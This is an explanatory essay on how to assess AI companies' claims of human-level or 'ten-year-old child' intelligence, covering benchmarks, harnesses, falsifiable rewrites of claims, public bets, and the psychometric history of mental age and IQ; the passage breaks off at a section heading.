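# Judging company claims of near-term human-level AI, such as "the level of a ten-year-old child"

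## What companies claim and the terms needed to judge it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) regularly announce that their systems have reached human-level intelligence, or soon will. Some are startups with a dozen employees, and others are among the largest in the field, such as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Investors and governments act on these announcements, but many of the claims depend on terms that have no agreed test. To judge a claim, readers need to know a few terms from AI testing, what kind of statement the company has made, and what evidence it has given.

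Suppose a company announces that its AI will soon be "at the level of a ten-year-old child". This example is invented, though several real claims come close to it. The claim is vague, although it sounds modest and even precise because everybody has met a ten-year-old. It doesn't specify which abilities count, how many of them the system must have, whether the child is average or bright, or how long "soon" is. A ten-year-old can do long division slowly, follow the plot of a film, notice that a friend is upset, pack a school bag and learn a new card game in a few minutes. A pocket calculator beats the child at division but can do none of the rest. If the finished system writes good essays but cannot pack the bag, the company could declare success and a critic could declare failure, and both would be reading the claim correctly.

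### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's. Researchers have not agreed on a single definition or test for it. "Human-level AI" is an even looser term, covering any AI that somebody says matches people, without specifying which people, at which tasks, or under what conditions. The comparator is the person or population that a system is said to match, such as the ten-year-old in the running example.

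Breadth and level of ability are separate, but company statements often conflate them. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser traced how the meaning of AGI had drifted from breadth towards superhuman ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that the two are independent: calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the systems behind chatbots) were barely articulate but general. On that view, AGI arrived several years ago. Ben Goertzel, one of the first researchers to describe their work as AGI, called the human level "an arbitrary point". A claim that a system is at the level of a ten-year-old involves both breadth and level, because a child has a wide range of abilities and a particular level in each.

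A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which allows people to compare systems. A benchmark score is little evidence for a claim about human level without a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Beijing's market regulator (2026) gives such a baseline in its *Specification of Visual Cognitive Ability Test of Artificial General Intelligence in Family Environment*, which took effect on 1 September 2026. An annex compares children with two unnamed AI models on eight tasks in a simulated home, such as packing a suitcase, doing a jigsaw and choosing a gift. The children average about 67% across the tasks and the models about 30% and 20%. Matching the children does not require full marks, since they score 50% at cleaning a room. One model scores 55% at packing the suitcase, compared with the children's 52%, but only 15% on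 the jigsaw, compared with their 88%.

The standard also penalises that kind of unevenness. The overall score is the mean across tasks minus a weighted standard deviation, with a weight that testers would normally set between 0.5 and 2. With a weight of 1, the models score 0.172 and 0.108, and applying the same formula to the children's row gives about 0.55. The annex's baseline is incomplete, however, because it labels the row "human children" without giving their ages or number, so nobody can read an age level off the table.

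The last term is harness, the software around a model that feeds it tasks, manages its memory and passes on its actions. A reported score depends on both the model and its harness. A language model cannot pick up a virtual suitcase by itself, so Peng, He and colleagues (2026) had to add modules for perception and action before they could test four models on eight such household tasks in *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence*. A poor result may reflect the modules as much as the model. A good harness can also raise a score. Puck reported that Poetiq, a startup of six people, achieved one of the highest scores then recorded on the benchmark ARC-AGI-2 in six months and with $40,000 of hardware, without training a large model of its own.

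### Claims of an age level

Aigo.ai, a company of twelve people, has made a claim like the running example. Its chief executive Peter Voss, who says he co-coined the term AGI in 2002, described the company's plans in *The Secret is Out* around the turn of 2025–26. He writes that the system has "roughly 3 and 4-year-old language and reasoning ability" and that the team is now expanding it to the level of a five-year-old. The staff teach it with simple examples and exercises, much as an adult teaches a small child, and intend to repeat the cycle until it reaches an adult level. The finished system should be able to learn any cognitive task that a smart, educated remote worker can.

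Voss's evidence is an assurance that the company validates each milestone with its own benchmarks and with "industry-standard cognitive tests". He does not name the tests, report a score, or mention any children who took the company's benchmarks. About half of the team are what he calls "AI Psychologists", who both write the lessons and build the tests, so a system may pass a test because the people who taught it knew what would be on it. The claim could still be true, but outsiders have no results to examine.

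The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), a non-profit organisation, has compared its AI to children of specific ages over a longer period. In April 2024, Yan's *Say hi to Tong Tong, world's first AGI child-image figure* reported that the institute's virtual child had the mindset and values of a three- or four-year-old. A year later, Al Bawaba's *China unveils first AI child* (2025) likened version 2.0 to a six-year-old. In March 2026, He Liang's *World's First General Intelligent Agent "Tong Tong" Version 3.0 Unveiled* put version 3.0 at the mental level of a child of five to six. The claimed age therefore stayed the same or fell slightly between the last two versions, although the institute's director reported breakthroughs in cognitive, social and spatial intelligence for that year. Probably nobody measured the versions on the same scale.

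This is odd, because BIGAI is better placed than most to do so. Peng and colleagues set out to measure an AI system's "cognitive age" from data on child development, and the institute is listed first among the organisations that drafted the Beijing standard. It also runs a public leaderboard, BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*, which measures models against stages of child development. The leaderboard has five models, all from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and does not include Tong Tong.

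A claim that an AI will reach a school level is also a claim about age. Kimera Systems, a company in Portland, Oregon, launched a phone assistant named Nigel in August 2016 as the first commercial "human-like intelligence technology" for connected devices, according to insideHPC's *Kimera Systems Delivers Nigel*. At the time, Cosmic Log's *A bot is born* called the company's use of the term AGI controversial. In June 2017, Kimera Systems (2017) placed Nigel "at the baby stage" and expected that within twelve months it would learn to read and write at an elementary-school level and gain a general understanding of cause and effect, social cues and common sense. American elementary schools take children from about five to about eleven, so an elementary-school level could be that of a ten-year-old or of a child still learning the alphabet.

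Kimera's evidence consisted of stories from a trial with selected users. Nigel had detected people silencing their phones in cinemas and after three days began to do it for them. It had learned to let only the babysitter's calls through when a couple went out to dinner. It had also answered a latecomer's text, "Is everyone there?", with "Everyone is here except you". None of these tasks requires reading or writing at any school level, and an ordinary program with access to location and calendar data could produce the same behaviour. Kimera Systems listed the last story among the milestones of the trial that began in August 2016, but insideHPC had already reported it at the launch as a result of earlier testing.

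Founders also use ages to criticize competitors. Bloomberg's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026) reported that Andrew Dai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, believes the big laboratories' models have the intelligence of a three-year-old when they have to make sense of images. The article appeared on the day his company, Elorian, announced $55 million in funding. Dai treats as a shortcoming the age that Aigo presents as an achievement. His claim is easier to test than Aigo's because he limits it to one ability.

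### Claims of arrival

Other companies say that AGI is already here, or nearly so. In December 2025 Jad Tarifi, the chief executive of the Tokyo startup Integral AI, presented what he called an AGI-capable model. Danaylov (2025) interviewed him for *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?* and came away impressed. The article describes a system that plans, acts, generates its own training data and keeps updating itself without losing what it has already learned, but it contains no test results. The word "capable" also matters, because Tarifi argued that the model can scale towards AGI, which is a weaker claim than that it has reached AGI.

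Integral AI defines AGI as a system that learns skills autonomously, masters them safely and reliably, and uses no more energy than a human would, according to *The Silent AGI Breakthrough?*, an enthusiastic blog post that draws on the company's launch page. HostZealot's *Japanese Startup Claims Creation of AGI* (2025) noted that this differs from the conventional definition. The difference is large, because the criteria compare the system with humans only on energy use, and this summary of them doesn't specify how many skills the system must learn or how hard they must be. A robot that taught itself to do a few simple chores safely and reliably, using no more energy than a human would, might qualify.

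Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further than Tarifi in the spring of 2026 and said that AGI had been achieved. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, Huang had in mind an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that creates a billion-dollar app that goes viral and then fades away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. People who heard only the headline would not have known that Huang himself ruled out much of what they might take AGI to mean.

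On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of the AGI era. When reporters asked whether the model could herald AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). The answer contains two hedges in eight words, and almost no later finding about Astra could prove it wrong. The report also mentions that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors to build the model and had other models supervise its training, but these facts describe the effort that went into Astra rather than what it can do. OpenAI published benchmark results too, including scores on ARC-AGI-3 that depend heavily on the harness. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, but faster.

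Outside firms have also claimed that AGI has arrived, and it matters whether they defined AGI before making the claim. The investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote "AGI is here, now" in *2026* while disclaiming any authority to propose a technical definition. The analyst firm Forrester published its definition thirteen months before judging, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026), that Astra met it. A reader may think Forrester's bar too low, and the firm itself adds that the model needs "the right harness". But because Forrester set the bar before it saw the model, it could have found that Astra fell short.

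### Claims of a fraction and claims of a date

A few months before Astra, Brockman said, "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there." Buntz, who reported the remark on 2 April 2026, took it to describe how close the field was to AGI. Brockman did not say what it was a percentage of. It could be the share of human tasks that AI can do, the share of the necessary research that is complete, or, given the wording "I'm", how far he had come towards being convinced. Each reading would need different evidence. The figure also does not indicate how much time is left, because the remaining 20 to 30% could be the hardest part.

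Brockman supported the claim with estimates and cases. He said that new models had gone from handling about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, that a physicist had received a solution to a long-standing problem in twelve hours, and that an engineer on his team could now hand over low-level systems work from a design document. The cases may well be accurate, but he chose them, and the 80% figure covers tasks at a software company, not everything people do. Such percentages also have little in common with one another. In March 2025, a year before Brockman spoke, *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* already put the world 92% of the way to AGI.

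A claim that includes a date can still be hard to disprove. Fortune (2025) quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that human-or-better AI "could come as early as 2026". Read strictly, this gives only the earliest possible year, so it would still be true if AGI came in 2040. The same report noted that many academics regard such predictions as marketing, and that the predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. A commercial motive does not make a forecast wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for the evidence separately.

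Elon Musk's statements range from firm to barely testable. Sherwood News (2026) reported that he predicted AGI within two years in April 2024, gave his company xAI's next model, Grok 5, a 10% chance of being the first AGI in October 2025, and said in December 2025 that xAI could reach AGI as early as 2026. The first prediction can be checked on a known date, provided that AGI has been defined. If Grok 5 is not the first AGI, that does not refute the 10% estimate, which already gave that outcome a 90% chance. Voss's forecast is hard to test for a different reason. He expects adult-level AGI within 18 to 24 months if his company can add about 50 people, and that period does not begin until it hires them.

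### Why "child level" is not simply a low bar

By late 2026, a promise of child-level AI may sound out of date. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI cautioned that the unchecked results could contain errors. No ten-year-old does research mathematics, so readers might conclude that the strongest systems, often called frontier models, passed the child's level long ago.

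The conclusion does not follow, because these systems have a jagged profile, meaning they are far above people in some areas and far below them in others. Buntz reported that Brockman himself told an interviewer the technology was "absolutely superhuman at many tasks" but still struggled with some very basic ones. On BIGAI's leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69.1 out of 100 at selecting gifts, but 6.0 at a jigsaw puzzle and 3.3 at working out what buttons do.

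Those figures cover only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The harness may also have lowered the scores, since the two unnamed models in the Beijing standard scored 40% and 33% on a similar button task, and it would be strange if GPT-5 understood buttons so much less well. Even so, jigsaws and proofs require different abilities, and AI developers have not produced them in the order that children acquire them. A ten-year-old has years of practice with objects and other people but knows almost no mathematics. A company that claims its AI matches that child is claiming a particular mix of abilities, and success at research mathematics is evidence for only a small part of it.

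## Rewriting a vague claim so that it can fail

Nobody can test a claim about a mix of abilities until someone specifies the mix. A testable claim states eight things: the system and its version, the comparator, the tasks, the conditions, the statistic, the threshold, the date and the judge. To rewrite a company's claim, an assessor takes these from the company's own words as far as possible, supplies the rest, and marks which is which. The claim "our AI will soon be at the level of a ten-year-old child" partly states two of them, the comparator and the date.

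### What goes wrong when a field is empty

If a claim does not name one system and version, a company can support it with the combined successes of several. In September 2026, within days of declaring the AGI era, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in the mathematics of fluids. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that a more capable internal model had produced the proof, while GPT-6 Astra had only helped formalize and verify it. The proof is therefore weak evidence for a claim about Astra.

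If a claim doesn't specify which children the system will be compared with, the company can test the system first and then look for children it beats, such as those reading in a second language. If the claim doesn't specify the tasks, the company can publish only the exercises that went well.

The conditions include tools, time, help and prior training. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast connected Astra to the puzzle game Portal and paused the game whenever the model was thinking. The full recordings last about 24 hours, and a highlights video without the pauses lasts about two. Whether Astra plays as fast as a person depends on whether the claim counts the pauses. The harness also affected Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, which was 62.7% with a neutral harness and 99.9% with one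 that preserved its reasoning between requests.

The statistic is the number the assessor calculates from the results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so people who gave up do not count. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people complete a level, with a median of 50 actions. An AI that completes it in 60 actions misses the baseline, although it has done better than the 60 people who never finished. Claiming that an AI is as good as the median player is therefore different from claiming that it is as good as the median player who finished.

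A threshold prevents arguments about how much success is enough. Forrester described Astra as just barely over the thresholds for two of its three AGI criteria, under a headline announcing that AGI had arrived. Readers need to know beforehand whether a system must meet all three criteria or only two. Without a date, a company can answer every failure by asking for more time, and without a judge, it usually ends up grading its own work.

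The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra filled in most of these fields in a real forecast comparing AI to a ten-year-old. In January 2026, she predicted on her blog Planned Obsolescence, with 80% confidence, that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon or a similar video game "at least as well as a typical ten year old". She ruled out special training for the game and allowed only a generic harness. She acknowledged in a footnote that a precise forecast would also need a limit on the computing budget. She did not say how to measure whether an AI plays "as well as" a child.

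That gap mattered in August, when Cotra's *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) counted the forecast as already achieved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had finished one Pokémon game after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Anthropic's Fable had finished another in about 50 hours. Cotra thought Fable's time was fairly close to a child's, but preferred to compare computation. She estimated that a child's brain performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and that a frontier model uses 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> per token (a word or piece of a word). At those rates, 50 hours of a child's play takes as much computation as 450 million tokens.

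Her verdict may well be right, but she gave no measured times for ten-year-olds, the figure for the brain is a rough estimate, and she chose the measure after seeing the result. She also judged her own forecast with the help of two AI models, one of them Fable.

### Whether "human-level" refers to anything

Part of the vagueness comes from the word "human". Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" cannot define AGI because it gives no fixed standard of comparison. People differ in culture, upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and researchers have not agreed on which tasks to use, how to combine the results or what resources to allow. Majumdar adds that using a representative group of people would not solve the problem, because humans are not uniformly general. They fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and they understand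 everyday language largely because they have adapted to it.

He proposes to treat AGI as a relation between a system A and four other things: a family of tasks, a distribution μ that gives the probability of each task, a performance measure Π, and a budget B of computing, memory, practice, time and tools. The system must then satisfy nine conditions. The one for breadth is:

P<sub>τ∼μ</sub>(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

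In words, when an assessor draws a task τ at random from μ, the system must reach the performance level θ with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted failure rate. Suppose that δ is 10% and that a system always passes school exercises but always fails household chores. The same system meets the condition if exercises make up 95% of the tasks but not if they make up 80%. Majumdar therefore calls a claim of AGI without a stated mix of tasks undefined rather than false.

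The objections that people differ and that humans are not general defeat the bare phrase "human-level", but not a claim with stated parameters. An assessor can account for differences between people by naming a population and a statistic, such as the median score of 500 ten-year-olds from ordinary schools. The lack of human generality matters little for a claim of child level, because a system can match a child without being able to do everything. If the children fail at large sums, the system can fail at them too and still match the children.

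Majumdar's theorems are also narrower than some of his summaries of them. He writes that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. But his proof shifts weight onto a task that the system fails, and it works only if the shift is larger than δ, the permitted failure rate. If that rate is 10%, the mix has to change by more than 10%. His proof that robustness cannot be universal has a similar gap, since it works only if the claim permits no failures.

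Another theorem shows that no program can read the code of any AI system and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. Majumdar also argues that no finite set of results can settle the question for every possible mix of tasks. An assessor can still fix one mix, draw 400 new tasks from it and count the passes. If the system passes 90% of them, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. Majumdar's own list also doesn't require a claim to specify whom the system matches, by when, or who decides.

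### Why a vague claim rarely fails

Open fields make it hard for a claim to fail, because each possible reading gives the company another chance to be right. Suppose, for illustration, that the ten-year-old claim leaves four fields open and each has three plausible readings. The child could be struggling, average or bright. The tasks could be school tests, chores or video games. The system could work alone, with tools or with hints from a person. The threshold could be half the tasks, most of them or all of them. The claim could then have 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 different meanings.

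Suppose each statement has only a 5% chance of coming true, independently of the others. The probability that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.95<sup>81</sup>, or about 98%. The company can then point to that one and say it kept its promise. Fixing one field leaves 27 statements and lowers the probability to 75%. Fixing two lowers it to 37%, three to 14%, and all four to 5%.

In practice the readings are correlated, so the probability that at least one comes true is lower than 98%. A system that matches bright children at a task will normally match average ones too, and a system that can work alone can usually work with hints. The probability would be about 40% if the 81 readings behaved like ten independent ones, and 5% if they all succeeded or failed together. The true figure for a given claim is between 5% and 98%, and calculating it requires knowing how the readings are related.

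After Astra's release, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said "I do think we're there". AGI Society observed that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. If Astra meets any of the dozens of proposed definitions of AGI, the two men's supporters can cite that one, and its failure to meet the others doesn't refute either claim.

### Two company claims, field by field

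Aigo.ai's claim to have reached the level of three- and four-year-olds is a good candidate for rewriting because an assessor could test it now. The right-hand column below shows one way to rewrite it.

| Field | What Voss stated | What the assessor supplies |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Our system", with no version | The version in use on the day of the test, with no changes during it |
| Comparator | Three- and four-year-olds | 200 four-year-olds who speak the language of the test at home |
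| Tasks | Language and reasoning, including learning new tasks | New exercises in both areas, written by outsiders |
| Conditions | None for the tests | The same instructions and time as the children, and no help from staff |
| Statistic | None | The system's average over ten runs and the children's median |
| Threshold | "Roughly" that level | At least the children's median in both areas |
| Date | Already reached | A test by 31 March 2027 |
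| Judge | The company, using its own benchmarks and unnamed cognitive tests | A child psychologist with no stake in the company |

The rewritten claim fails if the system reaches the children's median in language but not in reasoning, whatever else it can do. Voss mentioned both three- and four-year-olds, so the choice of four-year-olds is open to challenge. A fair assessor would also test three-year-olds and report both comparisons.

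Integral AI gave more of the required details when it announced its "AGI-capable model" in a December 2025 press release. The company says in the release that it has successfully tested a system that learns new skills autonomously, safely and efficiently, which suggests that "capable" means the model already meets the company's criteria.

| Field | What Integral AI stated | What the assessor supplies |
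|---|---|---|
| System | "AGI-capable model", with no version | The version that the company tested for the release |
| Comparator | A human learning the same skill, for energy use only | Adults new to each skill, for both energy use and performance |
| Tasks | Entirely new skills in novel domains | Twenty manual skills that outsiders choose |
| Conditions | No existing datasets and no human intervention | One robot for all the skills, and ten hours of practice per skill for robot and people alike |
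| Statistic | Total energy spent on learning | Energy use of the whole human body, and the share of skills mastered |
| Threshold | No more energy than the human, and no catastrophic risks or unintended side effects | 16 of the 20 skills at the level of the median adult, with no injury or damage |
| Date | Already reached | A test by 31 March 2027 |
| Judge | The company's engineers | An independent robotics laboratory |

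The energy criterion is less exact than it looks and still leaves room for dispute. A resting human body uses roughly 100 watts and the brain alone about 20, so ten hours of practice uses about 1 kilowatt-hour if the assessor counts the whole body, or 0.2 if only the brain counts. The company would also have to say whether the robot's total includes the energy used to train its model before practice began. If it does, the company could fairly ask the assessor to include the energy the adult used while growing up.

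If an assessor tests either rewritten claim, Voss could reasonably object that he had other exercises in mind. The assessor can prevent this by sending the company the table before the test and asking it to accept or correct each entry. If the company refuses, the original claim may still be true, but investors have no definite version of it to rely on.

Rewriting a claim can also make it easier to meet. In her August post, Cotra noted that she had chosen her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them disproportionately easy for AI systems. She found that AI had decisively solved the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but she could not tell whether an AI could yet organize a birthday party for about 20 guests. Success at the party is harder to specify than the answer to a mathematics problem, because guests reply late and the cake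 has to suit the theme. An assessor who keeps only the tasks that are easy to score will drop much of what people picture when they think of a capable ten-year-old.

### Two targets that people can settle

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published a bet on 30 December 2024 that fills in nearly every field. Gary Marcus is a scientist and a prominent sceptic of current AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

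1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
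5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

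If Brundage wins the bet, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. A panel that both accept will decide the winner. The two men suggest limiting each task to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, and they do not allow ten completely separate systems. They left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

The threshold is much higher than the average human level. Marcus and Brundage count four tasks that suit ordinary adults, two that require experts and four that push the limits of the most proficient humans. A system that did all of the first six would still need two of the last four to pass. Nearly every adult would fail this test. Success would be strong evidence of generality, as Marcus and Brundage agree, but failure would not show that AI falls short of ordinary people, let alone of ten-year-olds.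 In early 2025, 54 forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). Marcus still uses the tasks as a standard, and he cited them in reply to Huang's claim in September 2026.

Metaculus also hosts a longer-running question with a lower bar. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, asked for the date of the first such system. The original title was Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, and the criteria under it were meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person. A single system must be able to:

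- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a program and a person and try to tell them apart, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admission exam, from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
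- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified, so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. The question's author wanted to exclude a bundle of specialized programs. Either a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers settles the question. In a dispute, the author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Accepting the developers' statement is a weakness when judging companies, because a company's own announcement can then count as evidence for its claim.

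### How exact criteria age

The Metaculus criteria were precise in 2020, but several have since become harder to apply. One refers to the silver prize of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest last held in 2019, so forecasters now have to imagine what would have won it. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted this criterion as a demanding test with reasonably well-informed judges, which is sensible but leaves more to opinion than a real prize would.

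The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which an outsider can hardly confirm now that developers train models on such large collections of text. That limit was meant to separate mathematical ability from familiarity with the exam, so a high score is no longer enough to show mathematical ability.

A system can also pass a test without the ability that the test was supposed to reveal. GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that’s better at Montezuma’s Revenge than humans* reported on a program that found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally all of them. The program specialised in playing games and could not have attempted an SAT problem. The limit on playing time and the rule about a unified system help to exclude such programs, but people easily forget these rules when they count successes. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a post in which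 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, treated three of the four criteria as met. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the pronoun test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, although the question requires a single system to pass them all.

Only the Atari game remained by Mollick's count, so the date of "weakly general AI" may now depend on whether anyone tests a system on an old video game under the right conditions. Marcus and Brundage anticipated this problem by letting their panel count a task that is technically feasible at a modest cost, even if nobody has attempted it. This prevents a lack of commercial interest from deciding the bet, but the judges must then estimate what a system would have done.

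Judging a claim probably requires some discretion. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports five principles for prizes from Shieber (2016), who argues that the Loebner Prize did not meet all of them. Three of the principles are that the public should be able to inspect the results, that a winner should meet an absolute standard rather than merely beat the other entrants, and that judges should apply the spirit of the rules rather than the letter. An assessor can follow the last of these by writing next to each test which ability it is meant to measure, and by naming in advance who may replace a test that has ended or become too familiar.

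Marcus and Brundage have already had to revise their wording. They specified that the biographies and obituaries must match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task on proofs, they limited it to proofs that rest on existing libraries of formal mathematics and set the threshold at 20 successes out of 20 papers. The new wording also lets a proof depend on extra pages from other papers, but the number of pages allowed is still marked "TBA". They should set this number before anyone presents a system to the panel.

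## What "the level of a ten-year-old" measures

Marcus and Brundage had to list their tasks one by one. A company that promises "the level of a ten-year-old" seems to offer a simpler standard, a point on a scale that psychologists have used for more than a century. Psychologists made that scale to compare children with other children, and many came to distrust it even for that purpose.

### From mental age to IQ

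In 1905 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a series of short tests to identify schoolchildren who needed extra help. Three years later they sorted the tests by age, from three to thirteen. They expected a ten-year-old to recite the months in 15 seconds with no more than one mistake, name nine coins, and use the words "Paris", "fortune" and "stream" in one or two sentences. A child's result became a mental age, which *Binet's Error* (Anderson, 2017) defines as the age for which that score would be average.

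The ages came from what French children could do, not from a theory of the mind. According to Macmillan's *Early and Modern Tests of Mental Abilities*, a textbook chapter, the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman found that the Paris questions and age norms worked poorly with Californian schoolchildren. In his 1916 revision, he left only 19 of Binet's 54 tests at their original ages. He moved the others up or down, or dropped them, until the average five-year-old scored a mental age of five, and so on. A mental age of ten therefore means performing as well as the average ten-year-old in the norming sample, the group whose results other people's scores are compared with.

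Under Terman's scoring rules, each of the six tests for age ten adds two months to a child's mental age, and each of the eight tests for age twelve adds three. A child who passes every test up to age nine, three of the tests for ten and one for twelve has a mental age of nine years and nine months. A child who passes every test up to age nine, none for ten and four for twelve has a mental age of ten. Few children would produce the second pattern, but a machine with uneven abilities easily could.

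Binet compared mental age with real age by subtracting one from the other. A gap of two years is much more serious at four than at twelve, so the German psychologist William Stern divided instead, as Kovacs and Pléh (2023), in *William Stern*, describe. Psychologists later multiplied his quotient by 100 to give the intelligence quotient, or IQ:

ratio IQ = mental age ÷ age × 100

The ratio formula for IQ divides mental age by actual age and multiplies by 100. A four-year-old with a mental age of two has an IQ of 50, and a twelve-year-old with a mental age of ten has an IQ of 83. The formula fails for adults because average scores stop rising somewhere between the ages of 14 and 18, so a typical forty-year-old who scores like a typical sixteen-year-old would have an IQ of 40. It also fails for machines because they have no age in the relevant sense, and a two-year-old model that scored like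 a ten-year-old child would have an IQ of 500.

Test makers, most influentially David Wechsler, replaced the ratio with a deviation IQ, which compares people only with others of the same age:

deviation IQ = 100 + 15z

An IQ score is based on how many standard deviations a person is above or below the average for their age group. A ten-year-old and a forty-year-old with an IQ of 100 are both average for their age, although the adult can answer harder questions. If a company reports an IQ for its system without naming the age group, nobody can tell whether the system matches a child or an adult.

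### Why psychologists distrust age levels

An age equivalent is the age at which the typical child obtains a given test score. It hides how much children of the same age differ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, which at age ten corresponds to about 1.5 years of mental age. The average nine-year-old's score then has this position among ten-year-olds:

z = (9 − 10) ÷ 1.5 ≈ −0.67

On a bell curve, about a quarter of ten-year-olds score below the average nine-year-old, and another quarter score above the average eleven-year-old. The scores of two ten-year-olds chosen at random differ by the equivalent of about 1.7 years on average, so a company that announced progress from the nine-year-old to the ten-year-old level would be reporting a step smaller than that average difference.

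Parents and teachers can mistake this ordinary spread for a problem. A textbook from BCcampus, a Canadian open-education organisation, gives the example of an eight-year-old whose vocabulary score is typical of a child aged six years and ten months. The child may appear impaired, but the age equivalent does not account for the normal range.

The score gain that corresponds to one year also varies along the scale. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* illustrates this with one of the company's picture vocabulary tests. A raw score of 50 corresponds to an age of four years, and a score of 55 to four years and four months. Near the top of the test, a score of 165 corresponds to sixteen years and four months, and 170 to eighteen years and two months. The same five-point gain corresponds to four months in the first case and 22 months in the second. If an AI system gained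 five points every month, its age equivalent would rise slowly at first and later by almost two years in a single month, so a company could present steady progress as acceleration.

For the same reason, Pearson warns testers not to add, subtract or average age equivalents. A system with a vocabulary age of sixteen and a puzzle age of four would have an average age of ten but would not resemble any ten-year-old. *TILLS Frequently Asked Question*, by Elena Plante and Michele Anderson, explains why a current test of language and literacy leaves out age equivalents.

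Mental age also has two definitions, which give different numbers. The psychologist Thurstone explained in *The Mental Age Concept* (1926) that a score can have a mental age of eight because eight-year-olds average that score, or because the people who get that score are eight on average. The two definitions would agree only if age and score correlated perfectly. The second also depends on who takes the test. If adults are included, the people who score the same as the average sixteen-year-old might have an average age of 35 or more.

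A company's claim that its system is at "the level of a ten-year-old" may mean that ten-year-olds average the same score as the system, or that a person who gave the system's answers would probably be ten. Thurstone proposed replacing mental age with a percentile within an age group. The claim would then read "the 50th percentile of ten-year-olds on this test", which still compares the system with children but doesn't suggest that a year is a fixed unit of intelligence.

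Children at the same level can also think differently. A bright eight-year-old, an average ten-year-old and a slow twelve-year-old may all have a mental age of ten, but Anderson cites older research finding that such children had different strengths and weaknesses. He believes that growing up mainly improves children's control over their thinking, such as suppressing a wrong answer, while children of the same age differ mainly in how fast they process information. Other psychologists attribute both the changes with age and the differences within an age group to speed, but the finding about matched children does not depend on which explanation is right.

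Schools have the same problem with reading ages. CEM's *What are the minimum and maximum age equivalent scores for Reading* advises teachers to treat a reading age of sixteen as a very good score for the child's age, not as a sign that the child reads like a typical sixteen-year-old. Similarly, an AI system with a reading age of ten may read very differently from a ten-year-old.

### Three claims behind one phrase

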